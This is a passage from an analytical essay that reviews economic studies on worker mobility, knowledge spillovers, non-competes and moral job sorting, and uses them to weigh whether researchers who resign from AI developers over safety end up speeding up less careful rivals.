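| Inventors of the citing patent | Extra citations a year | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or with colleagues | 0.0135 | 46% |
| Past collaborators, without the recruit | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Other people at the hiring firm | 0.0095 | 32% |
| Total | 0.0296 | 100% |

Almost half of the rise in a firm's citations to a recruit's earlier patents came from recruits building on their own ideas. Only about a third came from people who had never worked with the recruit on a patent, and the rest came from people who had. The recruit's share hardly shrank, though Singh and Agrawal had expected it to fall quickly as the knowledge spread. Recruits accounted for about half of the increase right after they arrived, and for at least eight years they still made more than a third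 of the firm's citations to their earlier patents.

### Joining a rival but declining capabilities work

This division matters if a leaver joins a less careful developer on the condition of working only on safety. Suppose the benefit of an AI researcher's know-how divides in the same way as these citations. If the recruit never applied it to capabilities, the developer would miss out on 46 percent of the benefit and save about 2.2 days instead of four. Close collaborators might also gain less, since they would be working with the recruit on something else. Without their share as well, the saving would fall to about 1.3 days.

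So the refusal would considerably reduce the recruit's help, but not eliminate it. How much remained would depend on what the recruit knew and how discreet they were, since a remark over lunch can be enough to pass on a result or a warning. Someone who has turned down capabilities work on principle would probably be more careful than the inventors in these studies, who had little reason to keep quiet about patents that anyone could read.

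Recruits may also affect their colleagues without telling them anything. In *Learning by hiring*, Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro studied how a new scientist's arrival affects the work of academic scientists already there. They argued that existing staff compare themselves with the newcomer as well as learning from them, and expected the benefit to be larger for staff who had joined more recently. A well-known leaver who works only on safety could conceivably have some of this effect on capabilities staff, though it would presumably be strongest on the safety team.

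Singh and Agrawal's sample can't show whether safety-motivated resignations speed up less careful developers, because it includes hardly anyone like the engineers who resign for that reason. They could follow only inventors who obtained patents at both firms, so the sample omits anyone who stopped inventing after the move, whether to manage other people or for reasons of conscience. This omission could bias the estimate in either direction, since a manager might pass on a great deal of knowledge and someone who moved into unrelated work might pass on none.

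The same findings do suggest that such a leaver could negotiate. Singh and Agrawal, considering who captures the financial gains, pointed out that a recruit has bargaining power if the firm depends on the recruit personally to make use of the recruit's ideas. A leaver could instead use that power to get a written limit on the work, though an employer that mainly wants help with capabilities may withdraw the offer.

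### Knowledge that flows back to the old employer

The formula counts only losses for the source. But people who change employers usually keep their old friends, and these friends can share information in both directions. Song and colleagues found that engineers who had returned to Taiwan often asked former colleagues in the United States for technical advice and exchanged information with them.

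Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, tested whether firms that lose inventors learn from the firms that hire them. They studied 154 semiconductor firms and 450 moves by inventors between 1980 and 1994. For each pair of firms, they counted how often one cited the other's patents, and controlled for alliances, similar technology, past citations and inventors who had moved in the opposite direction. A firm that had lost an inventor to a distant firm in the previous five years cited that firm's patents about 25 percent more often. The loss made no significant difference if the two firms were in the same metropolitan area or, for foreign firms, the same country.

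Friendship is one possible explanation. Another is that people start paying attention to a company after a colleague moves there, and notice work that had been public all along. Neighboring firms already have so many contacts that one more adds little. However, the evidence for the return flow is weaker than the 25 percent figure suggests. Corredoira and Rosenkopf also tried three other statistical models, each with its own drawbacks. They found no significant effect of losing an inventor in one of them, and no clear difference between near and distant moves in any of them.

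If the pattern holds for AI, a developer in San Francisco that loses a researcher to a neighbor will learn little from the departure that it would not have learned anyway. It might learn more if the researcher moved to Paris or Beijing. This would partly offset the loss for a careful developer whose former employee joins a distant rival. But it could also help a less careful developer whose researcher leaves for a more careful one. The staff left behind would have a friend at the more careful developer and a new reason to follow its work, so some know-how could flow back to the company the researcher had objected to.

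### What citations miss

A citation is evidence that somebody used an idea, or at least that the idea was relevant, but it doesn't show how much time the idea saved. One citation may represent a year of avoided work and another an afternoon's reading, so none of these estimates can be converted into days and substituted for g. Studies of firms' output and profit come closer to measuring the practical benefit.

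Patent examiners add some citations, including some to patents the inventor may never have seen. Corredoira and Rosenkopf argued that this makes the results noisier without biasing them, since an engineer's job change gives an examiner no reason to add more citations. Singh and Agrawal saw an advantage in the examiners' additions, because inventors sometimes leave out citations for strategic reasons. They could not check what difference the examiners made because there was no usable data for the years they studied.

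A more serious difficulty is that firms do not hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of who left IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work and the kind of know-how they held affected their chances of moving to another firm. Employers also seem to watch what people publish. Wu (2024) found that a new research paper affected job moves most for authors working outside six of the largest technology companies. Singh and Agrawal warned that their estimate applies to the people firms chose to recruit, and that the firms' next choices would probably have contributed less. They also could not rule out that firms sometimes hired inventors whose ideas they were about to use anyway.

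Patent-citation estimates of how much knowledge engineers take to a new employer are probably too high for many people who resign over safety. These people leave because of their own objections, and the company that eventually hires them may not have been looking for any particular idea. The exception would be a prominent researcher whom rivals had been trying to recruit for years.

Patent studies, however, are likely to understate the value of AI researchers who bring unpublished ideas to a new employer. AI developers keep much of their know-how unpatented. The US patent office publishes applications 18 months after filing, as Wu notes, and a developer might not want competitors to read about a useful training method even then. The chip firms in these studies relied on patents to protect their inventions, so much of what their engineers brought to new employers was skill in using ideas that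 were already public. An AI researcher may also bring ideas that the new employer could not have read about anywhere. Patent studies are especially likely to undervalue a researcher who knows which approaches failed, since nobody patents those.

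## What company records and changes in the law show about hiring from rivals

Patent studies can follow only patented ideas and the people who patent them, while payroll records cover other employees too. In several European countries, official records show who worked for whom each year. Economists have combined these records with firms' accounts and patent applications, which lets them test whether a firm does better after it hires from a rival and whether the rival does worse.

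### What hiring firms gain

In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012) studied Danish manufacturers that hired workers from more productive firms, meaning firms that produced more from the same amount of labor, equipment and materials. The hiring firms were more productive a year later. For the average firm, the gain was 0.35 percent a year. It was larger when the recruits had more education, skill or years of service, and it lasted for several years.

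A firm that is doing well might both produce more and afford recruits from better firms, even if those recruits taught it nothing. In a follow-up, *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility*, Stoyanov and Zubanov describe how they tried to rule this out. To explain a firm's output in 2002, for example, they would count the people it hired in 2001 from firms that had been more productive in 2000. They also controlled for the hiring firm's own productivity in the two previous years and for the recruits' general ability, which they estimated from the part of each person's earlier wage that did not depend on the employer.

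The study also included recruits from less productive firms as a control. If strong firms simply employ better people, recruits from weak firms should lower output about as much as recruits from strong firms raise it. But if the gain comes from knowledge, recruits from weak firms should not lower output, because nobody has to adopt a worse method.

The follow-up gave a smaller estimate. Recruits from more productive firms raised output by 0.1 percent in the year after hiring, just under a tenth of normal annual productivity growth. They made up about 2 percent of the workforce, so in a firm of 100 people, each of the two recruits would add about a fifth of a day of the firm's production. Even with the earlier estimate of 0.35 percent, each would add less than two thirds of a day if recruits made up the same share of the workforce.

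Both figures are far below the four days that the formula assumes for g, the time a recruit saves the hiring developer. But they are averages over all kinds of manufacturing workers, and a factory that learns a better method only produces a little more of the same thing, while an AI developer that learns which training method works may skip months of experiments. The Danish figures give a reason to doubt that an ordinary recruit saves four days, but they are very weak evidence about the time saved by hiring the rare researcher who knows about a four-month dead end.

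Stoyanov and Zubanov also calculated how the gain was divided. The hiring firm kept between 57 and 76 percent as profit, existing colleagues got 20 to 35 percent through higher wages, and the recruits who brought the knowledge got at most 8 percent. They think the most likely reason is that employers cannot easily tell which applicants know something useful, so they do not bid for them. AI companies that pay standout researchers $5 million a year evidently believe they can tell. Their bids show that they expect a large g from these researchers, but that is weaker evidence than a record of what such recruits went on to do.

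How much a firm gains also depends on what it already knows. The Swedish agency Tillväxtanalys found in *Productivity effects of knowledge transfers through inter-firm labour mobility* that recruits from knowledge-intensive firms raised both productivity and employment at the firms they joined, but the productivity gain seemed to require that the hiring firm already had some knowledge of its own. This fits the experience of the Korean chip makers, which had invested heavily in research before their recruits arrived. This requirement offers little reassurance about xAI or DeepSeek, since some of the companies at the bottom of the AI Safety Index are already good at training models.

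### Former employers that gained too

The formula also assumes that the source loses d, or three days, while it replaces the person. One Danish study implies that the source may gain overall from the departure. Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2014), in *Does the mobility of R&D labor increase innovation?*, studied patenting at every Danish firm that was active in research between 1999 and 2004. When research workers changed firms, patenting rose at the new employer, most of all when they came from firms that patented a lot. It also rose at the old employer if the worker had gone to another firm that patented.

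The average development employee who changed jobs contributed six times as much to the new firm's patent applications as a similar employee who had not moved, according to *The drive to innovate increases when employees change jobs* (2016), published by the Copenhagen Business School, where two of the three researchers worked. The employee who left also contributed three times as much to the old firm's applications as they would have by staying. In an earlier version of the study, *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* (2011), Kaiser and colleagues concluded that the benefit to the old employer outweighed the disruption and lost knowledge, presumably because people stayed in touch with their former colleagues. That would make d negative in the formula.

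An employee is unlikely to do three times as much for an employer by leaving it. A firm in a booming field is likely to file more patents, hire more people and lose more people at the same time, which would produce the same pattern without any help from former staff. Firms may also patent defensively. The economists Kim and Marschke proposed that a firm patents more when its scientists are more likely to leave with its ideas. If they are right, some of the old employer's extra patents are a response to the loss. Corredoira and Rosenkopf looked at citations among chip firms for the same flow of knowledge back to the old employer, and found mixed evidence.

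Even if companies do benefit when ordinary employees leave for other firms, they probably benefit less when people resign over safety. In the Danish data, the old employer gained only when the employee moved to another company that did similar research, and many people who resign over safety do not. Someone who has publicly accused a company of recklessness may also have fewer friends there to swap ideas with, or be less willing to help them.

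*Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows* (Dindaroğlu, 2014) gives a more moderate answer. It uses share prices to study whether investors value a US manufacturer more or less when scientists and engineers around it change jobs often. It compares the market value of more than a thousand firms over the 17 years up to 1993 with rates of job changes from a national household survey, measured separately by industry and by state. For each firm, it also measures how much research other firms had done in similar technologies, since recruits could bring that knowledge with them.

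Scientists' job changes both raised and lowered firms' value. When the share of scientists changing jobs in a state rose by one percentage point, a firm there with an average amount of other firms' knowledge around it gained as much as 6.5 percent in value through access to that knowledge. It lost a similar amount for other reasons, probably because its own people and knowledge were leaving, so the average firm about broke even. Firms with little related research around them lost value, and the losses were greater in more competitive industries. Firms that spent heavily on their own research did not lose more than the rest.

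Cause and effect were hard to separate here too, because people change jobs more often when an industry is thriving. Dindaroğlu therefore used only the part of the job-change rate that he could predict from factors unlikely to affect share prices directly, such as scientists' age and marital status and how strictly each state enforced non-compete clauses.

Leading AI developers are surrounded by related research, so on this evidence each may gain about as much from its rivals' former staff as it loses through its own. But the finding is about a steady exchange of people, and a developer that loses a worried researcher and hires nobody in return gets only the loss. The finding also concerns the value of firms, not the speed of the technology. If developers all learn from one another and none gets ahead, investors may see no change while the whole industry moves faster.

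### How much a missing collaborator costs

When someone resigns, their colleagues may slow down for the same reason the person left, such as a failing project. A sudden death has no such connection to the work, so economists have used deaths to measure how losing a colleague affects the work of those who remain. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor with the same birth year and number of patent applications, then compared what happened to the two groups' co-inventors.

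Eight years after the death, the co-inventors were earning 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, about $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15 percent. The gap opened gradually. Jaravel and colleagues think this is partly because inventions take time to finish and earn money, so in the first years the survivors were still earning from earlier projects. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, which suggests that the deaths caused the later difference.

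Most of the loss came from inventions that the pair could no longer make together. It was larger for pairs who had worked together intensively, and it seemed to come from experience they had built up together over several projects. Junior inventors were hurt by the death of a senior partner, but people who lost a partner from a lower earnings group suffered no significant loss. The effect was much larger when the inventor who died had been among the most cited 2 percent.

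Patenting rose slightly among colleagues at the same employer who had never patented with the dead inventor, perhaps because the death freed up promotions and resources. Each dead inventor in the sample had about three surviving co-inventors, so a 15 percent loss for each adds up to a little under half of one inventor's output. The employer also loses the dead inventor's own output until somebody takes over that work.

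For d, this implies that replacing a person does not end the delay, since the replacement has to build up years of shared experience with the team. The delay should be longest when a research leader resigns from a close group, and short when the person worked mostly alone. Three days could easily be too low in the first case. This also affects g, because a person who leaves a team behind loses whatever made the team productive together, so the new employer gets less than the old one had.

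German data are more reassuring for the employer. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors and followed the people who had patented with them in the previous ten years. Over the next five years, these co-inventors filed about 2 percent fewer patents on average. Those who worked for a different employer from the inventor who died filed about 5 percent fewer, while those at the same employer filed as many as before.

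Poege and colleagues attribute this to bargaining power. An employer that has lost an inventor needs someone who understands the unfinished work. The former collaborators are usually the best candidates, so they can ask for money, equipment or a better position. In the year after the death, they were less likely to leave than the comparison group and more likely to get a promotion, mainly when the dead inventor had held a senior position. An AI developer with a large research budget could presumably offer the same things to a team that had lost its leader.

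The US study does not show the same protection. Jaravel and colleagues found a loss of about the same size among inventors who stayed with their employer after the death. They followed people for longer, and the two countries' labor markets differ, but neither difference clearly explains the conflict. A resignation should hurt the collaborators less than a death, because they can still call the person who left. Poege and colleagues make this point when they explain why they did not study job moves. This would not hold if the resignation persuaded others on the team to leave too.

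### Star analysts who changed banks

If much of a person's productivity depends on their team and employer, it should fall when they move. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) tested this in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, using data on 1,052 star Wall Street analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. They suit the test because they can cover the same companies at a new bank the day after leaving the old one. When a bank hired a star, the star's performance dropped sharply, the star's new group worked less well, and the bank's market value fell. The stars also tended not to stay long.

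Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the drop in analysts' performance after a move lasted at least five years on average. It was worst for those who moved alone or to a bank with weaker capabilities. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks recovered after two years, and those who went to a better bank or brought colleagues along suffered no significant decline. Investors reacted worst when a bank hired a star from a more capable competitor.

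Some of the decline in analysts' performance after a move may have happened anyway, because banks hire analysts at the height of their reputation, and anyone picked at a peak is likely to do worse afterward. This does not easily explain why analysts who brought their teammates did better than those who came alone, although stronger analysts may have found it easier to persuade teammates to come. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, attributes stars' success mainly to the employer and its internal networks. He notes that female stars often continued to do well after a move, which he puts down to their relying less on male-dominated networks and choosing the new employer more carefully.

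A researcher who resigns alone from a leading developer and joins a weaker one makes the kind of move after which analysts did worst. If such a person saves a less careful developer two days instead of four, while recruits to careful developers still save four, the leaver's expected help to less careful developers, G, falls from 0.67 days to 0.47. Many leavers may choose employers as carefully as Groysberg says women do, but they presumably choose for safety rather than for how well the new team suits them.

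Groysberg's findings lower the estimate of g for people hired for their skill. They matter much less for recruits who know something specific, such as which approaches failed, because that knowledge remains useful without their old team.

The next table shows how many days a careful developer's lead over a single, less careful rival shrinks when an employee resigns. The employee's chances of joining each kind of developer are the same as before. A negative d means the source gains from the departure, as Kaiser and colleagues concluded.

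| Effect of the vacancy on the source (d) | g = 1 | g = 4 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains one day (d = −1) | −0.83 | −0.33 | 2.35 |
| No effect (d = 0) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3.35 |
| Loses three days (d = 3) | 3.17 | 3.67 | 6.35 |

If the German finding holds for AI and d is close to zero, the total loss is small for most people who resign, but nearly all of it comes from know-how that reaches rivals. The original assumption of three days makes the loss larger, but a smaller share of it comes from that know-how. So a critic of these resignations cannot include the vacancy to get a large estimate of the harm and then attribute that harm to leaked knowledge.

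### When the law stops people from moving

All the studies of job moves are complicated by firms choosing whom to hire and people choosing where to go. A change in state law avoids part of this problem because it affects everyone in the state at once, whatever their plans. Several such changes have involved non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving.

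The best-known legal change happened in Michigan in 1985, when the state reversed its policy and began to enforce non-compete clauses, apparently by accident. The change was therefore probably not a response to lobbying by employers who were losing staff, which would have made its effect on job moves harder to isolate. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared how inventors' job moves changed in Michigan and elsewhere over the same period, to remove the effect of national booms and slumps. It also accounted for upheavals in the car industry, which dominated the state's economy.

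Enforcing non-competes reduced moves between employers, especially among inventors with firm-specific skills and specialists in narrow technical fields. Researchers who train frontier models are such specialists, and their few possible employers are nearly all competitors, so a non-compete would probably restrict them more than it restricts most engineers.

Marx (2011) interviewed and surveyed engineers and found that those barred by non-competes from joining a competitor commonly took "career detours", working outside their main field. This method is weaker than the Michigan comparison at separating the effect of non-competes from selection, since engineers who sign them may differ from those who refuse. But it let engineers explain why they changed fields, which payroll records can't show.

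If a researcher resigns over safety and spends the next year outside AI, the reason may be a contract that barred them from joining a competitor, rather than a moral objection to working for less careful developers. Anyone who counts where leavers went therefore needs to know which of them were free to join a competitor.

Other researchers have used changes in the law across many states to test whether restricting moves between firms slows innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that when a state made noncompete clauses easier to enforce, firms spent more on research but produced fewer patents. Inventors changed jobs less often, and people started fewer businesses. Further evidence suggested that knowledge spread more slowly as a result. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor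 Mobility*, also found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, with a larger effect on the most novel patents.

Patents may fall without innovation falling, because a firm that can stop its staff from leaving can rely on secrecy and has less reason to patent. Researchers who had found a similar decline argue against this explanation in a ProMarket article. If firms had switched to secrecy, they would have stopped patenting manufacturing processes in particular, which are easier to hide than products already on sale, but the mix of patents hardly changed.

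Economists generally read these results as a case against non-competes, but for anyone who wants dangerous technology to advance more slowly, they are a case for them. They are also the best evidence for the objection's premise, because industries do seem to move faster when people can take know-how from one firm to another. The studies can't show how much of this comes from each person, though, because a change in the law affects start-ups and research budgets as well as job moves. The blocked moves also had no particular direction, whereas the argument about AI depends on whether people move to more or less careful developers.

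A non-compete applies to careful and careless competitors alike. By the formula's numbers, stopping a leaver from joining any other frontier developer would prevent 0.67 days of help to less careful developers. It would also prevent an average of 1.8 days of help to the careful developers who might have hired the person. If the leaver was leaving a less careful company, the clause would mostly protect that company.

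### Non-competes and lawsuits among AI developers

California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, does not enforce non-competes against employees, with few exceptions. According to Dindaroğlu, the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this policy gave Silicon Valley its early advantage over the technology companies around Boston. Dindaroğlu also quotes a Silicon Valley chief executive whose company did "A&D", for "acquire and develop", instead of R&D. Most of the evidence on job moves in this section comes from places where leaving for a competitor was harder, so know-how may well spread faster among AI developers in California than among Danish factories.

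British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable in length and scope. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, used non-competes of up to a year for some of its AI staff in the UK and kept paying them while they waited. If the value of what a researcher knows halves every six months, a year's wait would reduce the saving g from four days to one, and a leaver's expected help to less careful developers from 0.67 days to 0.17. The half-life is invented, and skill would last longer than knowledge of particular results.

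The wait does nothing about the vacancy, and it delays a move to a more careful developer as long as a move to a less careful one. But a year's pay gives someone who resigns over safety time to look into a new employer, so they don't have to take the first offer.

US companies that cannot use non-competes can still sue over trade secrets. People may use their general skills at a competitor, but they may not take or use confidential information that their old employer has tried to protect. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A court placed temporary restrictions on him. Judges grant such orders to prevent possible harm while a case continues, before deciding whether anyone stole anything.

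In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged it, or that the employees used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

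At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Neither the complaint nor the ruling therefore established whether any secrets reached OpenAI. xAI claimed in the suits that its know-how was worth a great deal to a competitor, but a company suing for damages has a strong incentive to claim that.

Neither suit concerned a safety-motivated resignation. If the allegations were true, know-how went from xAI to OpenAI, which scores well above xAI in the AI Safety Index. The objection is about transfers in the opposite direction, from more careful developers to less careful ones.

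Few such cases come to court, but that is a poor measure of how often know-how moves. Carr and Gorman (2001), as summarized by Dindaroğlu, argued that firms that sue former employees over trade secrets damage their own reputations and share prices. Alan Hyde, who studied Silicon Valley's labor market, added that good candidates avoid employers that might restrict their next move. An AI company that sued a researcher who had resigned over safety would run these risks and also draw court and press attention to the researcher's reasons for leaving.

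## Whether people with moral objections choose different employers

The reply to the objection depends on what economists call sorting, in which people with different values end up at different employers. Sorting is why q_L, the chance of joining a less careful developer, is 10 percent for leavers and 50 percent for ordinary movers in the formula. Both numbers are invented, so it matters whether sorting is nearly that strong in reality.

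### Who takes a job that harms others

Ordinary job records rarely show whether people avoid an employer for moral reasons, because jobs also differ in pay, hours and prospects. Schneider, Brun and Weber therefore set up small labor markets in a Zurich laboratory where only the morality of the job varied (*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, 2024).

The study first measured how much each of 240 participants minded acting immorally. Each participant saw a die roll in private and reported a number to someone else. Higher numbers paid the participant more, but a false report could cost the other person money and remove a child's malaria treatment from a donation to UNICEF. About 28 percent of participants lied for gain. Nearly all the others told the truth every time, so they are called honest here.

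The participants then competed for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. In each round they could name the lowest pay they would accept or stay out, and computer-run firms hired those who asked for the least. The job was to advise a real client who had to pick one of ten options. Nine each earned the client a franc and paid for a malaria treatment, while the tenth earned nothing and took a treatment away. Some groups had to recommend one of the good options. Others had to recommend the bad one and state in writing that it would save the most children.

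Almost everyone offered to do the harmless job. When the job was harmful, participants who had lied about the die offered to work in 91 percent of rounds, and honest participants in 62 percent. In an average round, firms hired 76 percent of the liars and 50 percent of the honest participants. More than a fifth of the honest participants never offered to do the harmful job. Pay for the harmless job settled near 2.9 francs a round, and the harmful job paid about 2.6 francs more. This gap did not close over the rounds, even though the people who stayed out could see what the others were earning.

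The honest participants may have refused the job to prevent harm, since no one gave bad advice if it went unfilled. Schneider and colleagues removed this motive in a second experiment with 354 participants, in which computer workers took any job that people left open. The harmful job was to pass on a false statement about gun deaths among American children and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Human workers could give up 0.2 francs of their pay to move less money, but the computer workers never did. Anyone who cared only about results therefore had a reason to take the job and limit the damage.

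Honest participants still took the job less often. Firms hired 44 percent of them in an average round, compared with 65 percent of those who had lied. One participant walked out and gave up the earnings, knowing this would not change the donations. In the last five rounds, the job paid about 0.95 francs, while a similar job that moved money to the gun-safety charity paid about 0.60. Schneider and colleagues concluded that people avoid such work mainly because they do not want to be part of it.

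This is good evidence for the reply, since it suggests that people with moral objections will turn down a job even when somebody else would do it. But the effect is weaker than the formula assumes. In both experiments, honest participants were only about a third less likely than liars to do the harmful work. If a leaver were a third less likely than an ordinary mover to join a less careful developer, q_L would be 0.33, and less careful rivals would gain about 1.6 days from each resignation instead of 0.67, which is still less than the 2.24 days they gain from an ordinary mover. The true q_L is probably lower, because giving up a career at a leading AI company takes more conviction than reporting a die roll truthfully.

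### How much pay people give up

Pay outside the laboratory shows a similar pattern. Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland how immoral they considered various industries, including tobacco and weapons, and compared the answers with wages. After adjusting for differences among workers and jobs, industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more, depending on the industries and raters included.

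Employers with a good reputation pay less. For *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) had 300 people rate 95 sectors by how environmentally sustainable they seemed. They then used Swedish records from 2001 to 2017 to compare the pay of men in the same occupation who had similar scores on the Swedish military's tests for recruits. Men in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8 percent less. Among people who had worked in both kinds of sector, the gap was about 5 percent. Within a single industry, the firms with the best environmental ratings paid about 4 percent less than the rest.

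Neither shorter hours nor faster raises explained the Swedish gap. The sustainable sectors also attracted people with more education and higher test scores, which fits the suggestion that a reputation for care helps a company recruit scarce staff. But some unmeasured advantage of these sectors could still account for part of the gap.

Experiments can isolate the effect of an employer's good works by telling only some applicants about them. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, did this on two websites where companies hire people for short tasks. On the first, 434 workers named the lowest pay they would accept for a one-minute job. Those who had read about the company's charitable giving asked for about 12 percent less, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without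 reading about the giving, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but most of this gap disappeared among those who had read about it.

On the second website, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131, so the message cut the average bid by 44 percent. Part of the gap came from a few very high bids, and leaving out extreme bids reduced it to about $30. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may itself have affected bids.

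The workers in Burbano's study who accepted lower pay tended to be those who took the charity program as a sign that the company would treat them fairly, so they may have been acting out of self-interest rather than principle. Some AI researchers may likewise prefer a careful developer because they expect it to be a better place to work, and a careless rival could win them over with better conditions.

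A 5 percent wage gap would do little to keep the most sought-after researchers away from a careless developer. For somebody earning $5 million a year, it is $250,000, which a rich competitor could easily add to an offer. However, wage gaps mostly reflect people who are close to indifferent between two employers. People who would refuse to work for an employer at any salary do not appear in its wages, and those who resign over safety are more likely than most to be among them.

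### What AI workers said they would do

Two older surveys asked AI workers about a different moral question, military work. In the fall of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization took up such work.

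Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, found much less opposition to military work in general. They surveyed AI professionals at US companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Thirty-eight percent felt positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. Only 160 of about 4,000 people replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But CSET later reported that a second survey also found most technology workers willing to do defense work.

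Saying that one would resign is much easier than resigning. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department contract for software that identifies objects in images. According to Aiken and colleagues, several of them resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, which removed the main reason for anyone else to leave. The small number of resignations is a reason to doubt that 31 percent of researchers would really have left over weapons, though it does not prove that the signers lacked conviction.

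Both surveys were conducted before ChatGPT was released and before pay reached its present level, and neither included a question about where people would go after resigning. No comparable survey of frontier developers' staff seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### Who signed the July 2026 letter

The best recent substitute is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that AI companies' employees signed in the summer of 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On the day it came out, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by the company's staff count on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi published the result in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

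| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. The Future of Life Institute's index ranks the three companies in the same order, and thezvi noted that xAI, near the bottom of the index, was missing from the letter. We would expect this pattern if worried people preferred to work for careful employers.

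The shares are rough. The Google figure is the least reliable, because 10,219 appears to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google. All three companies also employ many people who don't build models. A copy of the list saved the same day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* includes a recruiter and several sales staff, who would take little of the know-how that the objection concerns with them if they changed jobs.

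A signature is also a poor measure of concern. The letter asked only for preparations, so people with very different views could sign it. One OpenAI signer, Leo Gao, wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another, Dean Ball, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan for one. Some very worried people may have refused to sign because the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger.

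An employer's attitude also affects who signs. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed, and the company publicly supported the letter, so its employees risked little by signing. OpenAI also endorsed it, but people at other companies may have been less sure how their managers would react. Of the 1,134 signers on akrolsmir's copy, 267 withheld their names. Some employees with the same worries presumably did not sign.

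Even if Anthropic's staff are more worried, they may have become so after they joined. A company that often talks about the dangers of AI will probably persuade some of the people it hires. That would explain the pattern even if worried people were no more likely to choose Anthropic, and it would not show where staff go when they leave.

Concern does not reliably lead to resignation. Jacob Coxon, who signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but two colleagues who publicly backed some of Coxon's claims were still working there, according to Fortune. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company.

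### Why a leaver might still join a less careful developer

None of these studies tested whether people would refuse several million dollars a year. In the first Zurich experiment, participants could ask for as much as 50 francs a round, about 17 times what the harmless job paid, and the honest ones still stayed out of 38 percent of rounds. But nobody offered them 50 francs, and they could turn down a few francs without changing how they lived.

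AI researchers also have fewer alternatives. An office worker who objects to tobacco can do much the same job in another industry. A specialist in training frontier models has perhaps a dozen possible employers, and refusing all the careless ones may mean giving up the specialty. Averages over Swedish workers or Zurich students cannot predict how a few hundred of these specialists will choose. Exceptions among them could matter a great deal, because a few recruits could save a developer far more time than the rest.

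AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave early. This keeps some worried people from resigning, so those who resign anyway, like Coxon, who gave up some shares, are probably more committed than the colleagues who stay. However, a rival can offer to replace what they lost, and the richest rival may not be the most careful. People whose shares have already vested are freer to refuse such an offer, since they can often afford to stop working for a while.

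People who resign may also sincerely disagree with the usual rankings of AI developers. In the second Zurich experiment, only 12 percent of participants thought it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association, so nearly everyone agreed on which job was unethical. AI researchers have no such agreement about developers. Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalizes open models and that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on the power of a few companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers who were undergraduates in China trusted Chinese technology companies more than researchers who were undergraduates in the United States did.

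Someone who resigns over safety but accepts Mistral's argument could join the company in good conscience, and their know-how would still go to the developer with the lowest score. The same can happen with any company whose staff believe they should build powerful AI first because no rival would be as responsible. A recruit who comes to share that belief has a moral reason to help the company go faster.

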